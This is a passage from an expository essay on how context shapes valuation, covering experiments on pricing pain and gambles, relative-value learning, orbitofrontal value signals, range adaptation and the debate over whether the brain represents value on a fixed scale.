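| Electric shock, 5 or 10 volts | 5.59 francs | 16.43 francs | 1.72 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Heat, 48 or 50°C | 4.53 francs | 18.11 francs | 1.71 | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| Heat at 50°C, with painkilling cream or placebo | 5.19 francs | 20.66 francs | 1.84 | −0.52 to −0.36 |

In the experiment with creams, people given the painkiller rated the heat as more painful than people given the placebo did, but asked for much less money to feel it again. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that the people given the painkiller expected it to remove the pain completely, and overstated the pain when it didn't.

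That may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the researchers knew how hot the device was but not how much it hurt. If disappointment made the heat feel worse, the ratings were accurate and the prices were not. People's prices also correlated only weakly with their own ratings on the 0-to-10 scale (0.18 for shocks, 0.32 for heat and −0.15 with the creams). The prices are clearly a good guide to the strength of the stimulus, or to whether the skin was numb, but it is less certain how well they reflect what each person felt.

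These results don't conflict with the 2009 experiment, because the two teams varied different things. Vlaev and his colleagues found that the price of the same pain changed when the other options did, while Garagnani and colleagues kept the other options the same and found that the price changed with the pain. Prices can therefore depend on the other options and still show which of two pains people find worse, as long as both are priced among the same options.

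The Zurich results do count against a stronger claim, that people can price a pain only by comparing it with others they have just felt. Each participant had felt only one, yet those who had felt 50°C asked for four times as much as those who had felt 48°C. They may have compared it with burns they remembered. But if so, their backgrounds were similar enough for them to put similar prices on the same pain, which would be surprising if they were like the students whose social security numbers swayed their bids for a keyboard.

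Everyone in Zurich also saw the same list of sums, which may have helped them agree. Nobody asked for more than 40 francs, and the average price for the stronger pains was near the middle of that range. To test whether the list influenced the prices, researchers would have to give people different lists for the same pain.

### Choosing from the answers on offer

A similar test exists for gambles. Suppose someone would value a 50% chance of £200 at £80 if nobody suggested any figures. If she is asked to pick the nearest figure from £40, £50, £60 and £70, she should pick £70. If the figures are £90, £100, £110 and £120, she should pick £90. But if the list influences her valuation, she might pick £60 in the first case and £100 in the second.

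*Prospect Relativity* (Stewart, Chater and colleagues, 2003) used this design with 20 gambles. Fourteen students first said what each gamble was worth to them. Sixteen others then chose each gamble's worth from four figures. Eight of them saw only figures below the first group's average, and the other eight saw only figures above it. For a 60% chance of £400, for example, the low figures were £60, £80, £100 and £120.

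If people have their own values and simply pick the nearest figure, anyone whose value is nearer to the low list than to the high one should pick the lowest figure when shown the high list, and everyone else should pick the highest figure when shown the low list. One of these groups must include at least half of people, so at least one of the two figures should be chosen half the time or more, whatever people's values are. But neither figure was chosen that often. People spread their choices over the low list in much the same way as others did over the high one.

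The effect was weaker, but still present, when the same people saw low lists for some gambles and high lists for others. It also appeared among 60 professionals at a conference when the figures were far apart. For a 60% chance of £400, the widest lists in that version ran from £24 to £96 and from £144 to £216. Differences of that size are hard to explain as indifference between neighbouring figures.

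A list may still serve as a hint, since people who find a question difficult may assume that a sensible answer is somewhere in the middle. Stewart and colleagues therefore tried a version with real money, based on the rule that one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. Participants divided a sum into a certain amount and the prize of a gamble, such as £300 for sure and a 60% chance of £700. A researcher would then take the better part, so participants did best to make the two equally attractive. A different researcher ran the session, to discourage participants from reading the options as a clue to the taker's preferences. When participants had to pick from four ready-made divisions, which four they were offered still influenced their choice.

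The other options also affected which gambles people chose. Thirty people chose from ten gambles that ran from a 50% chance of £50 to a 95% chance of £5, and 19 of them took a 70% chance of £30 or something safer. Another group of about 30 saw only the five riskier gambles, of which the 70% chance of £30 was the safest. If their tastes were similar, about 19 should have taken it, but only five did. A third group saw only the five safer gambles, and the two restricted groups did not differ significantly in how they spread their choices from riskiest to safest. *Relativistic financial decisions* extended these findings to retirement saving and investment risk.

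These results count against expected utility theory and prospect theory, in which people value each gamble separately. But people's choices still followed a pattern. In one experiment, those who picked higher figures from the low lists also tended to pick higher figures from the high lists, with a correlation of 0.67. They seem to have had a fairly steady preference for a position in the list, such as second from the top, even though the amount at that position differed between lists.

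Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, describes judgements of this kind. An item's subjective value S depends partly on its rank and partly on how far it lies between the lowest and highest items:

S = c × (share of the other items it exceeds) + (1 − c) × (distance above the lowest item / full range)

If the items are £10, £20 and £100, then £20 exceeds half of the others but lies only 11% of the way up the range. With c at 0.5, its value is the average of these two figures, about 0.31. Adding £1,000 to every item would not change any of the values.

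### Whether earlier options matter

The effects in *Prospect Relativity* came from options people could see at the time. When 14 students priced 100 gambles in sequence, each gamble had no detectable effect on the price of the next. In another experiment, 35 people chose between gambles and sure amounts. Some of the choices were the same for everyone, while the rest made gambling look either attractive or unattractive. On the shared choices, people took the gamble 47% of the time when the other choices made gambling look attractive and 53% when they made it look unattractive. A contrast effect would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference was not significant, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect one of less than about 14 percentage points.

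These findings are hard to reconcile with theories in which people judge amounts against what they remember. They also seem at odds with the pain experiment, where the neighbouring shocks came before or after the one being priced. Repetition may explain the difference. Each pain block repeated the same two shock strengths, and Frydman and Jin's students saw hundreds of prizes from the same range, whereas a single earlier gamble adds little to anyone's experience. Another possible reason is that a gamble's odds and prize are printed on the page, so people need to rely on memory less than when they judge a sensation.

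The other options don't always change what people will pay in the same direction. In *Valuations of target items are drawn towards unavailable decoy items*, people looked at three products for four seconds before learning which one they could bid for. They bid more for a product when the other two were valuable and less when they were less valuable, both in the laboratory and in an online sample of 101 people. In the pain experiment, by contrast, people paid less to avoid medium shocks when the other shocks were severe.

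Someone who judges a product by how many others it beats should value it less when the others are expensive, so rank alone can't explain the bids. Imprecise coding fits them better, since people who had only a quick look would rely on expectations set by the neighbouring products. It can also account for contrast, where values shift away from those of the neighbouring products, as the experiments on hurried food ratings showed, but the theory needs a way to predict which effect will dominate.

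### Options learned in pairs

Context may also affect what people remember about an option. Suppose a shopper has only ever seen the Chianti beside a worse wine and the Rioja beside a better one. If she remembers only how each compared with the wine beside it, rather than how good each was, she will take the Chianti when the two first appear together, even if the Rioja is better.

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) tested this with 60 people, who learned about abstract symbols by trial and error. Some pairs of symbols offered a prize of €1 and others a prize of 10 cents. In each pair, one symbol won the prize 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. Further pairs involved losses of the same sizes. Afterwards, people chose between symbols from different pairs, without seeing the results.

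A symbol with a 25% chance of winning €1 is worth 25 cents on average, and one with a 75% chance of winning 10 cents is worth only 7.5 cents. Yet people preferred the second symbol, which had been the better one in its pair. They chose it 71% of the time across the whole test, compared with 41% for the first, and preferred it in direct comparisons too. They even preferred a symbol that lost 10 cents a quarter of the time to one that won 10 cents a quarter of the time.

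These people had not forgotten the stakes altogether. The model that best fitted their choices combined relative and absolute outcomes:

stored outcome = ω × relative outcome + (1 − ω) × absolute outcome

The relative outcome is 1 for the better result in a pair and 0 for the worse, whatever the stakes, so winning 10 cents in a small-stakes pair counts as 1, and so does avoiding a loss. If ω is the weight on the relative outcome and absolute outcomes are in euros, the 75% chance of 10 cents has an average stored value of 0.75ω + 0.075(1 − ω), and the 25% chance of €1 has a value of 0.25. The first is higher whenever ω is above about 0.26. A person can therefore make the costly mistake of preferring the 10-cent option even if nearly three quarters of the weight is on the absolute outcome.

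Other experiments had similar results. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* found that choices in new pairings were consistent with learning the difference between two outcomes instead of the worth of each. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, people learned about two options of equal worth, each paired with a different alternative. When the two were first offered together, about two thirds of participants preferred the same one, but the preference was no longer significant over four repetitions.

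*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* extended the research to about 560 people in several countries. They picked the better option about 80% of the time, whether the difference in average payoff was large or a tenth as large. Someone who stored absolute amounts should usually find the large difference easier to learn, so equal accuracy suggests relative learning. However, absolute learners with very little noise could do equally well on both.

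*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* offers a rival explanation, in which people register the absolute outcome, without rescaling it, and add an inner reward for having picked the best option available. The symbol with a 75% chance of 10 cents then seems better than it is because choosing it often felt like success. Experiments that offer options in pairs can hardly distinguish this explanation from relative learning, because the better option in a pair is always also at the top of its range.

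Sets of three options would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose an option that pays 50 appears in one set with 10 and 90, and in another with 40 and 90. It is halfway up the first range but only a fifth of the way up the second, so people who store an option's position in the range should prefer the version they learned in the first set. People who store absolute outcomes plus a bonus for success should be indifferent, because 50 wasn't the best option in either set. People who store rank should also be indifferent, because 50 was second in both.

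*A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, published in 2026, describes a model in which a person judges where each outcome falls within the range of the whole task and within the range of the present trial, then takes a weighted average of the two positions. Suppose outcomes in the whole task run from 0 to 100, and the position within the present trial gets 30% of the weight. An outcome of 20 that beats a 10 is worth 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44. An outcome of 40 that loses to a 60 is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.28, so the smaller outcome seems better. Even an outcome's position within the whole task depends on context, since it would change if the experiment included larger prizes.

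### Storing what later choices will require

Relative memories are enough for someone who will only choose within the pairs she knows. In *Human value learning and representation reflects rational adaptation to task demands*, Juechems, Altun and colleagues asked whether people store more when they expect to need it. Their participants advised makers of replica cars and antiques, and learned the market prices of six items in three fixed pairs. One group then chose only within those pairs, while the other also chose between items from different pairs. Both groups then learned about six new items, again in fixed pairs, and the researchers tested what they remembered.

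The most informative comparison was between an item that sold for about 280 and was the more expensive one in its pair, and two that sold for about 300 and 320 but were the cheaper ones in theirs. People who had only chosen within pairs tended to prefer the 280 item to both of the others, as they would if they had learned relative values. People who had learned to expect mixed pairs weakly preferred the 300 and 320 items. The difference between the groups was clear for the 320 item and borderline for the 300 one. When participants estimated each item's price, the second group's answers fitted absolute values better than relative ones, while neither kind of value consistently fitted the first group's answers better.

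The second group may simply have tried harder in the second round because their first was harder. But extra effort at relative learning would have strengthened their preference for the 280 item, so they must have stored something else. They had also made some mixed choices among the new items before the final test. They got no feedback on these choices, so they couldn't learn from them what an item was worth, but choosing may have prompted them to recall prices that were still fresh in memory.

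In this first experiment, the "absolute value" may have been just a remembered price, so the result is compatible with the label view. A larger online experiment with 224 people is more informative because it replaced the prices with chances of winning, which participants had to learn from a run of wins and losses. Again, those who expected mixed pairs chose better and gave estimates closer to absolute values.

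Neither experiment can show that the values were absolute in a stronger sense, because people who judged each item against everything they had seen in the session would also have ranked the items correctly. The results fit less well with a chooser who remembers only which options were best or acceptable, as in the models by Srivastava and Schrater. Both groups learned from the same kinds of pairs, and in each pair the same item was better. A record of winners would have led both groups to the 280 item, and the second group could not have learned from it that an item that always lost to its partner was worth more.

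## Whether the brain holds a value signal on a fixed scale

In the experiments with paired options, researchers had to infer what people had stored by looking at their choices. Neuroscientists can also look for the stored quantity in the brain. A value signal on a fixed scale would be activity that the brain uses to choose, with a given level of activity corresponding to the same worth whatever else is on offer.

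### Measuring value in drops of juice

To find such a signal, researchers first use trade-offs to work out what each option is worth to the chooser. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple juice, but four drops of apple to one of grape. Offered one drop of grape or three of apple, it takes each about half the time. A drop of grape is therefore worth three drops of apple to the monkey. Researchers can express every offer in drops of apple, so that two drops of grape count as six, and look for neurons whose firing follows these numbers. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) point out in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* that the method assumes value is proportional to amount.

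Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad used this method in 2006 to study the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys and found three groups of neurons. "Offer value" cells followed the value of one particular juice. "Chosen value" cells followed the value of the offer the monkey took, so three drops of apple counted the same as one of grape. The third group showed only which juice the monkey took. These three variables explained the recordings better than others the researchers tried, such as the total value of the two offers or the difference between their values.

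The firing did not depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right, so these neurons were not simply preparing a movement. Grattan and Glimcher (2014) tested this more thoroughly in *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*. Two monkeys looked towards 81 different places to get three kinds of juice, and neither the direction nor the length of the eye movement affected the neurons' activity.

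In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that offer value cells respond to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative is, which they called menu invariance. A cell that follows the value of apple juice does so whether the alternative is grape juice or water. If each juice has the same value in every pairing, a chooser who always takes the higher value can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Menu invariance could therefore explain why monkeys and people are mostly consistent, although a chooser without values can be consistent too.

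The signals also follow trade-offs that involve more than the kind and amount of juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list experiments in which orbitofrontal activity combined the amount of juice with its probability, the delay before it arrived or the effort it required. In another, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the activity followed that trade-off. In brain scans of people, activity in the region follows trade-offs between money and food, risk or delay. This activity is often nearer the midline than in monkeys, and the reason is unclear.

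In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys drank, they tired of one reward faster than the other, and both their choices and their orbitofrontal activity changed accordingly. This suggests that the neurons weren't tracking only the physical amount of juice.

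In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) used the random-price procedure with monkeys they had trained over several years to bid for juice. The monkeys' bids for identical amounts varied from trial to trial. The activity of their dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that respond to rewards and to signs of them, varied with the bids. Because the amount of juice stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence that a brain signal follows what a reward is worth to an animal at that moment. It is also evidence that some of the scatter in repeated prices comes from changes in the signal, not only from mistakes in reporting a fixed value.

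### Signals that depend on the alternatives

In 1999, before the discovery of menu invariance, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported that many orbitofrontal neurons respond to relative preference. Their monkeys preferred raisins to apple and apple to cereal. Each block of trials used only two of the three foods, and on each trial a picture showed the monkey which one it would get. One neuron fired in anticipation of apple when the other food in the block was cereal, but not when it was raisins.

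Of 65 neurons that distinguished between the foods, 40 depended on the pairing in this way. Twenty-seven of them fired more for the better food in the block and 13 for the worse one. The other 25 neurons responded almost entirely to raisins or to cereal, whatever the other food was.

*Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, by Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005), reports an even larger effect. Monkeys saw pictures that each signalled an even chance of juice or nothing. The volume of juice was 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 millilitres, depending on the picture. The largest volume exceeded the expected amount by 0.25 millilitres and the smallest by only 0.025, yet dopamine neurons responded almost identically to all three volumes when the juice came. In another test, 0.15 millilitres raised the neurons' activity when the alternative was 0.05, and lowered it when the alternative was 0.5.

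These neurons did respond more to larger volumes when no picture had announced the juice, and their response to the pictures also rose with the average volume to expect. Only their response to the outcome of a prediction was rescaled. That response indicates how surprising the outcome is, which is useful for learning, but a monkey may not use it to choose between two pictures. So Tobler and colleagues' result is strong evidence that this signal has no fixed scale, but weak evidence that the same is true of every other brain signal.

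Relative signals are common elsewhere too. In *Relative reward processing in primate striatum*, Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz found them in nearly half of the neurons they studied in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives signals from the orbitofrontal cortex. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports that 28% of medial orbitofrontal neurons followed the value of one option relative to the other.

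Some of this activity may result from comparing options. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other. Once the second appeared, the activity of many neurons varied with the difference in value between the two. The options may still have had separate values, because a brain that values each option first and then compares them would need such a signal.

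### Range adaptation

A neuron can fire only so fast, but the things people choose between range from ice creams to cars. Orbitofrontal neurons cope with this by range adaptation, in which the same span of firing covers whatever range of values is currently on offer. Padoa-Schioppa (2010) summarised it in a formula:

firing rate = baseline + span × (value of the offer / range of values)

Suppose a neuron has a baseline of 0 and a span of 20 spikes per second. It first meets offers of 0 to 4 drops, and later offers of 0 to 10:

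| Offer | Firing when offers run from 0 to 4 drops | Firing when offers run from 0 to 10 drops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 drops | 10 | 4 |
| 4 drops | 20 | 8 |
| 5 drops | not offered | 10 |
| 10 drops | not offered | 20 |

A firing rate of 10 corresponds to 2 drops when the range is narrow and to 5 when it is wide, so nobody could tell from the firing alone how much juice was on offer. The advantage is precision, because an extra drop adds 5 spikes when the range is narrow and only 2 when it is wide, and a difference of 5 is easier to detect if firing is noisy. Frydman and Jin used the same principle to explain their students' choices between gambles.

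Padoa-Schioppa derived the formula from 937 responses of offer value cells, recorded with offer ranges that differed up to fivefold. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, neurons adjust partly from one trial to the next, but full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. This helps to reconcile menu invariance with relative coding, because a neuron's response can be independent of which juice is the alternative on a particular trial and still adjust to the range of offers over many trials.

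Padoa-Schioppa and Cai therefore interpret the 1999 results as range adaptation rather than ranking. The results fit both interpretations because the experiment offered foods in pairs, as the experiments with symbols did. If all three foods appeared in one block and the animal liked apple nearly as much as raisins, a neuron that tracked value would fire almost as much for apple as for raisins, while one that tracked rank would respond to apple at a rate halfway between its rates for raisins and cereal.

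### Whether later stages can correct for the change of scale

If the brain chose by comparing raw firing rates, range adaptation would cause mistakes. Suppose a monkey likes apple and grape juice equally, but offers of apple run from 0 to 4 drops and offers of grape from 0 to 10. Apple neurons then add 5 spikes per drop and grape neurons add 2. Three drops of apple would produce a rate of 15 and five drops of grape a rate of 10, so the monkey would choose the smaller drink.

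*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys don't make this mistake. Their preferences between juices stayed the same when the experimenters changed the ranges, so a later stage of the decision must correct for the adaptation. It could weight each signal by its range. In the example, apple would then score 15 × 4 = 60 and grape 10 × 10 = 100, and the monkey would correctly take the grape.

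The correction restores the right choice without requiring a fixed scale. Weights of 2 and 5 would work as well as 4 and 10, because only their ratio matters. A monkey could therefore choose correctly between apple and grape in every session even if no signal in its brain represented the same value from one session to the next.

The correction may also be incomplete. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that monkeys' utility curves shifted part of the way towards the range of rewards on offer, and describes orbitofrontal recordings with a similar partial shift. The students whose utility curves changed with the amounts they saw behaved in much the same way, as did the people in Bavard and colleagues' experiment, who came to prefer a symbol with a lower average payoff. One would expect this kind of mistake from someone who had learned two options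 on different scales and then compared them without fully correcting for the difference.

Range adaptation also complicates the claim that these neurons use a common currency, a single scale for all goods. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that an offer value cell's firing range does not depend on whether its juice is the preferred one, so the best offer of apple juice and the best offer of grape juice can produce equal firing even if the monkey much prefers grape. Chosen value cells put different juices on one scale, but their activity reflects the option the monkey takes. Offer value cells could supply the input to a choice, but only after a later stage has converted their signals into the same units.

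### The case against value

In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not represent value at all in many choices. They define value as a single number that gives the worth of an item by itself, in a currency common to all goods. They accept that the brain can work out such a number when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does.

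Their first argument is that a signal can correlate with value without representing it. Better rewards also attract more attention, cause more arousal and prompt more vigorous movements, and the animal learns more from them. Neurons might even respond only to which juice is on offer. Suppose each neuron has a different firing rate for each of three juices, in an order unrelated to the monkey's preferences. By chance, the firing rates of one neuron in six will match the monkey's order of preference, and those of another one in six will match the reverse order, so a third of the neurons will seem to represent value. In actual recordings, some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to it.

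Of these alternatives, movement preparation is an unlikely explanation for neurons that respond identically to 81 different eye movements. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, by Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), reports distinct patterns of activity for value and for the choice itself. The identity of the food does not fully explain the 1999 results either. If the neurons whose responses did not depend on the pairing had responded to identity alone, about a third of them should have responded to apple, the middle food, but only one neuron did so in every comparison. Attention is harder to rule out, because the best and worst foods may stand out more.

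Hayden and Niv's second argument would apply even to perfect recordings. Researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will be correlated with the inferred value. To show that neurons follow value and not merely preference, researchers would have to find a case in which the two differ. They have no independent measure of value, so they could not recognise such a case. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem".

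Hayden and Niv suggest using procedures that change what people choose without changing what the options are worth, such as directing people's attention to one of them. Orbitofrontal activity changes after such procedures, and they count this as evidence against the value interpretation. But a defender of value could reply that the procedure made the option more valuable to the person. The availability of this reply is a weakness in the case for value signals, though it also prevents critics from showing that a signal is not value.

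Hayden and Niv also propose testing whether two new offers of 0.1 millilitres together produce the same neural activity as one offer of 0.2, as they should if neurons represent value. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. A match would be hard to explain by a shared movement or by attention, but neurons that tracked only the total volume of juice would also produce it. A mixed offer would be a better test. If a monkey is indifferent between four drops of apple juice and a mixture of one drop of apple and one of grape, neurons that represent value should respond equally to both, even the first time the mixture appears.

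### Choosing without a value for each option

Hayden and Niv also describe how an animal could come to choose well by learning directly what to do, without valuing its options. One such method is the actor-critic model. The "critic" learns how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over everything the animal might do there. The "actor" holds a tendency towards each action. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the tendency to repeat it grows, and if worse, it shrinks.

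Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor's tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the animal always takes the third action. No other policy would earn more juice, but the tendencies no longer show that the fourth action is equally good or that the second is better than the first. During learning, the tendencies might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. A researcher who recorded them at that stage would find that they correlate with the amount of juice and might conclude that they were values.

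Honeybees choosing a new nest provide a similar example. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways, such as size and exposure to wind, and each scout checks only three or four of them, poorly. Scouts that find a good enough site advertise it, and they compete for followers until one site wins. A site's number of followers is related to its quality, but no bee has worked out the site's overall value. Hayden and Niv point out that many models of decisions in the brain involve a similar competition.

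Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw as behavioural evidence for direct learning. Participants saw the results of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. Their choices, and activity deep in their brains, suggested that they became more inclined towards one option while becoming less inclined towards the other, instead of tracking each option's average payoff. But Hayden and Niv acknowledge that some of the context effects they attribute to direct learning could also come from values that adapt to the range on offer.

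Hayden and Niv also argue against something narrower than inner value in general. The shifting estimates in the imprecise-coding view are inner values, but they would not count as value by Hayden and Niv's definition. The recordings of range adaptation are evidence against a fixed scale whether or not Hayden and Niv are right that values are usually absent.

### Changing choices with an electrode

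Defenders of value signals have continued to develop their case, though not in direct reply to Hayden and Niv. According to a summary of Padoa-Schioppa's research from Washington University in St. Louis, there is a "broad consensus" that neurons explicitly represent values, but these signals could serve learning, attention or emotion instead of choice, and recordings alone can't show which. His group therefore changed the neurons' activity and watched what happened to the monkeys' choices.

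In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. Neurons for different juices are mixed together there, so an electrode can't excite the apple neurons alone. Range adaptation offers a way round this. Suppose apple neurons fire 5 times per drop and grape neurons fire twice per drop, and the current adds 2 spikes to each. The extra activity is equivalent to 0.4 drops of apple but a whole drop of grape, so the monkey should choose grape more often.

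The current did bias choices in a way that depended on the ranges. This result is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because attention or arousal would not obviously favour a juice according to its range. It also supports the idea that later stages correct for adaptation, because 2 extra spikes on each side would cancel out if the brain compared raw firing rates.

Stronger current made the monkeys' choices more erratic. When the two offers appeared one after the other, this happened only if the current was on during the second offer, which is when the monkey can first compare them. But a strong current can spread to nearby nerve fibres and disturb other areas. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) therefore used currents of 5 to 15 microamperes, compared with 25 to 125 in the earlier experiments.

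Ballesta and colleagues applied the weak current during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. It did not change how many drops of one juice the monkeys would trade for another in either case, but it again made their choices more erratic when applied during the second offer. The monkeys made no more failed attempts than usual and took no longer to respond, so they had probably not lost interest. The researchers concluded that the current disrupted the comparison of the two values but not the values themselves. They added that there is no causal evidence of this kind for rival theories, including those in which people choose without explicitly comparing values.

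These experiments show that orbitofrontal activity helps to cause choices, and the simplest explanation is that it represents how good each offer is. They don't show that the scale is fixed. In fact, the 2020 method depends on the same increase in firing corresponding to more juice in one range of offers than in another. The experiments also don't rule out that the neurons carry a learned tendency to take each juice. That tendency would grow with the amount on offer, and a current could strengthen it too.

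Defenders also argue that these cells would be enough to make a choice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 paper that uses the orbitofrontal cortex as its case study, includes in its list of support for the value theory models in which neurons of the recorded types generate decisions based on value. Such models show that the brain could choose this way, but to find out whether it needs to, researchers have to see what happens when the region is damaged or silent.

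### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex affects choice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study in which patients with this damage chose between combinations of foods. The patients had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, more often than healthy people did. Monkeys with damage to the central part of the region, but not the medial part, are less likely to switch to another food after eating their fill of one.

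However, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues) found that rats could choose normally without the medial orbitofrontal cortex. Six rats touched a screen to choose between offers that differed in the number of pellets and their flavour, such as banana or bacon. The researchers had put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in the area so that they could suppress them with a laser while the rat was deciding. If the area supplied the value of each flavour, the rats should have ignored flavour when the laser was on and taken whichever offer had more pellets.

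On average, one pellet of the preferred flavour was worth 1.649 of the other with the laser off and 1.65 with it on. The experiment was precise enough to detect a change of about a tenth. The rats' choices were no more erratic with the laser on, and their trade-offs remained consistent across flavours. To be consistent, a rat that treats one banana pellet as worth two bacon ones, and one bacon pellet as worth 1.5 grape ones, should treat one banana pellet as worth three grape ones. The rats roughly met this condition whether the laser was on or off. This is good evidence that they behaved as if they had a common scale, because separate rules for each pair of flavours would not have to multiply out like this.

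The same laboratory had earlier silenced the lateral part of the region, again without affecting these choices. Gardner and colleagues suggest that several brain circuits can support such choices in parallel, so losing one makes little difference. Their result is evidence against the idea that all values pass through one area, but not against the existence of values.

A finding of no effect is convincing only if the silencing worked, and the journal at first rejected Gardner and colleagues' paper over this. One reviewer thought, according to the published reviews, that testing had begun two to three weeks after the researchers injected the virus carrying the protein, which might have been too soon. The researchers appealed, explaining that they had waited seven to eight weeks, and the journal invited them to resubmit. They also reported that the laser reduced the firing of neurons in slices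 of the rats' brains and made rats give up sooner when each new pellet required more lever presses. The same reviewer noted that this second effect was small, at about two pellets, and asked whether any manipulation had ever shifted the rats' trade-offs.

Another reviewer suggested that the rats' choices had become nearly automatic because they knew the options so well. The rats saw 11 offers repeatedly in sessions of roughly 150 to 350 trials, so they could have learned what to touch for each one, much as Hayden and Niv propose. Gardner and colleagues checked the first 30% of each session, when the pairing was least familiar, and still found no effect. But they agreed this was not a fair test, because the rats had already practised every pairing.

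Two later studies of rodents found the opposite. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex in mice choosing between juices. The mice's trade-offs changed erratically and their choices became more variable. Ballesta and colleagues add that the mice fell back on habits, such as taking the same juice as last time or always licking on one side. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that rats needed both a nearby part of the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the striatum to make economic choices.

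Neither study contradicts the finding about the medial part, but both are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding about the lateral part. The method may explain some of the difference. In the mice, the light excited neurons that inhibit their neighbours, and recordings confirmed a large effect on the area. Gardner and colleagues' laser acted directly on the neurons that carried the protein, and may have left more of the area working. Practice could also matter. Researchers could test this by silencing the same area in the same animals during familiar choices and during choices between foods the animals have never seen together. If the area works out values only when an animal has no learned response to use, silencing it should disrupt the new choices but not the familiar ones.

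## Whether models without utility really avoid it

An animal that learns directly what to do, as Hayden and Niv propose, could choose well without valuing its options. Supporters of decision by sampling, of the label model and of various rules of thumb make similar claims about people. They can mean at least three things when they say that a person chooses without utility:

- She stores no value for each option. A shopper may work out how good the Rioja is each time she sees it, and then forget the answer.
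- She has no fixed scale. She may have one figure for the Rioja in a supermarket and another in a restaurant, and no way of comparing the two.
- No number in her calculation does utility's job. Nothing she works out rises with how good an option is, trades off against other things such as probability, and settles what she takes.

A model can do without stored values and fixed scales and still contain a number that serves the same purpose as utility. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, gives an example from decision field theory. Suppose an employer is torn between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who has the better work ethic. If a third candidate much like A applies, A is chosen much less often, while B is chosen almost as often as before. In the model, the employer's attention moves back and forth between the two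 attributes, and each candidate's total grows when the current attribute favours them. Only B's total grows when the employer thinks about work ethic, but A's and the newcomer's both grow when the employer thinks about personality, so those two divide the choices A used to win. If A and B were each chosen half the time before, the split might now be 25% for A, 25% for the newcomer and 50% for B.

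The totals depend on who else has applied, so the employer has no fixed scale, but she still picks the candidate with the highest total. Walasek and Brown argued that effects like this are hard to understand if people have a single currency of value. Their objection applies to a fixed scale, but not to a total that the employer builds up while she deliberates.

Decision by sampling also includes such a number. The person compares an amount with others she remembers, and each comparison shows only which is larger. But she then counts how many remembered amounts it exceeds, and the count indicates how much better one amount is than another. If $10 exceeds five of the eight amounts she remembers and $60 exceeds seven, she can weigh the difference between the counts against a difference in probability. Sripada classes decision by sampling among theories in which people know which option is better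 but not by how much, though that is true only of each single comparison.

### The label model's lottery formula

Srivastava and colleagues claim to reproduce economic behaviour "without recourse to utility functions". The best place to check this is their formula for gambles. In their model, the worth of a sum m, written ψ(m), is the share of the sums a person has met that are no larger than m. Suppose a gamble pays a high sum h with probability q and a low sum l otherwise, and the alternative is a sure sum s. The gamble's score is

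q × [ψ(h) − ψ(s)] + (1 − q) × [ψ(l) − ψ(s)]

and she should gamble if the score is above zero.

If ψ(m) = 1 − 1/m, a simple member of the Pareto family, then 1 is worth 0, 2 is worth 0.5 and 10 is worth 0.9. Compared with a sure 2, an even chance of 10 or 1 scores 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05, so she takes the sure 2 even though the gamble pays 5.5 on average.

Collecting the terms turns the score into

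qψ(h) + (1 − q)ψ(l) − ψ(s)

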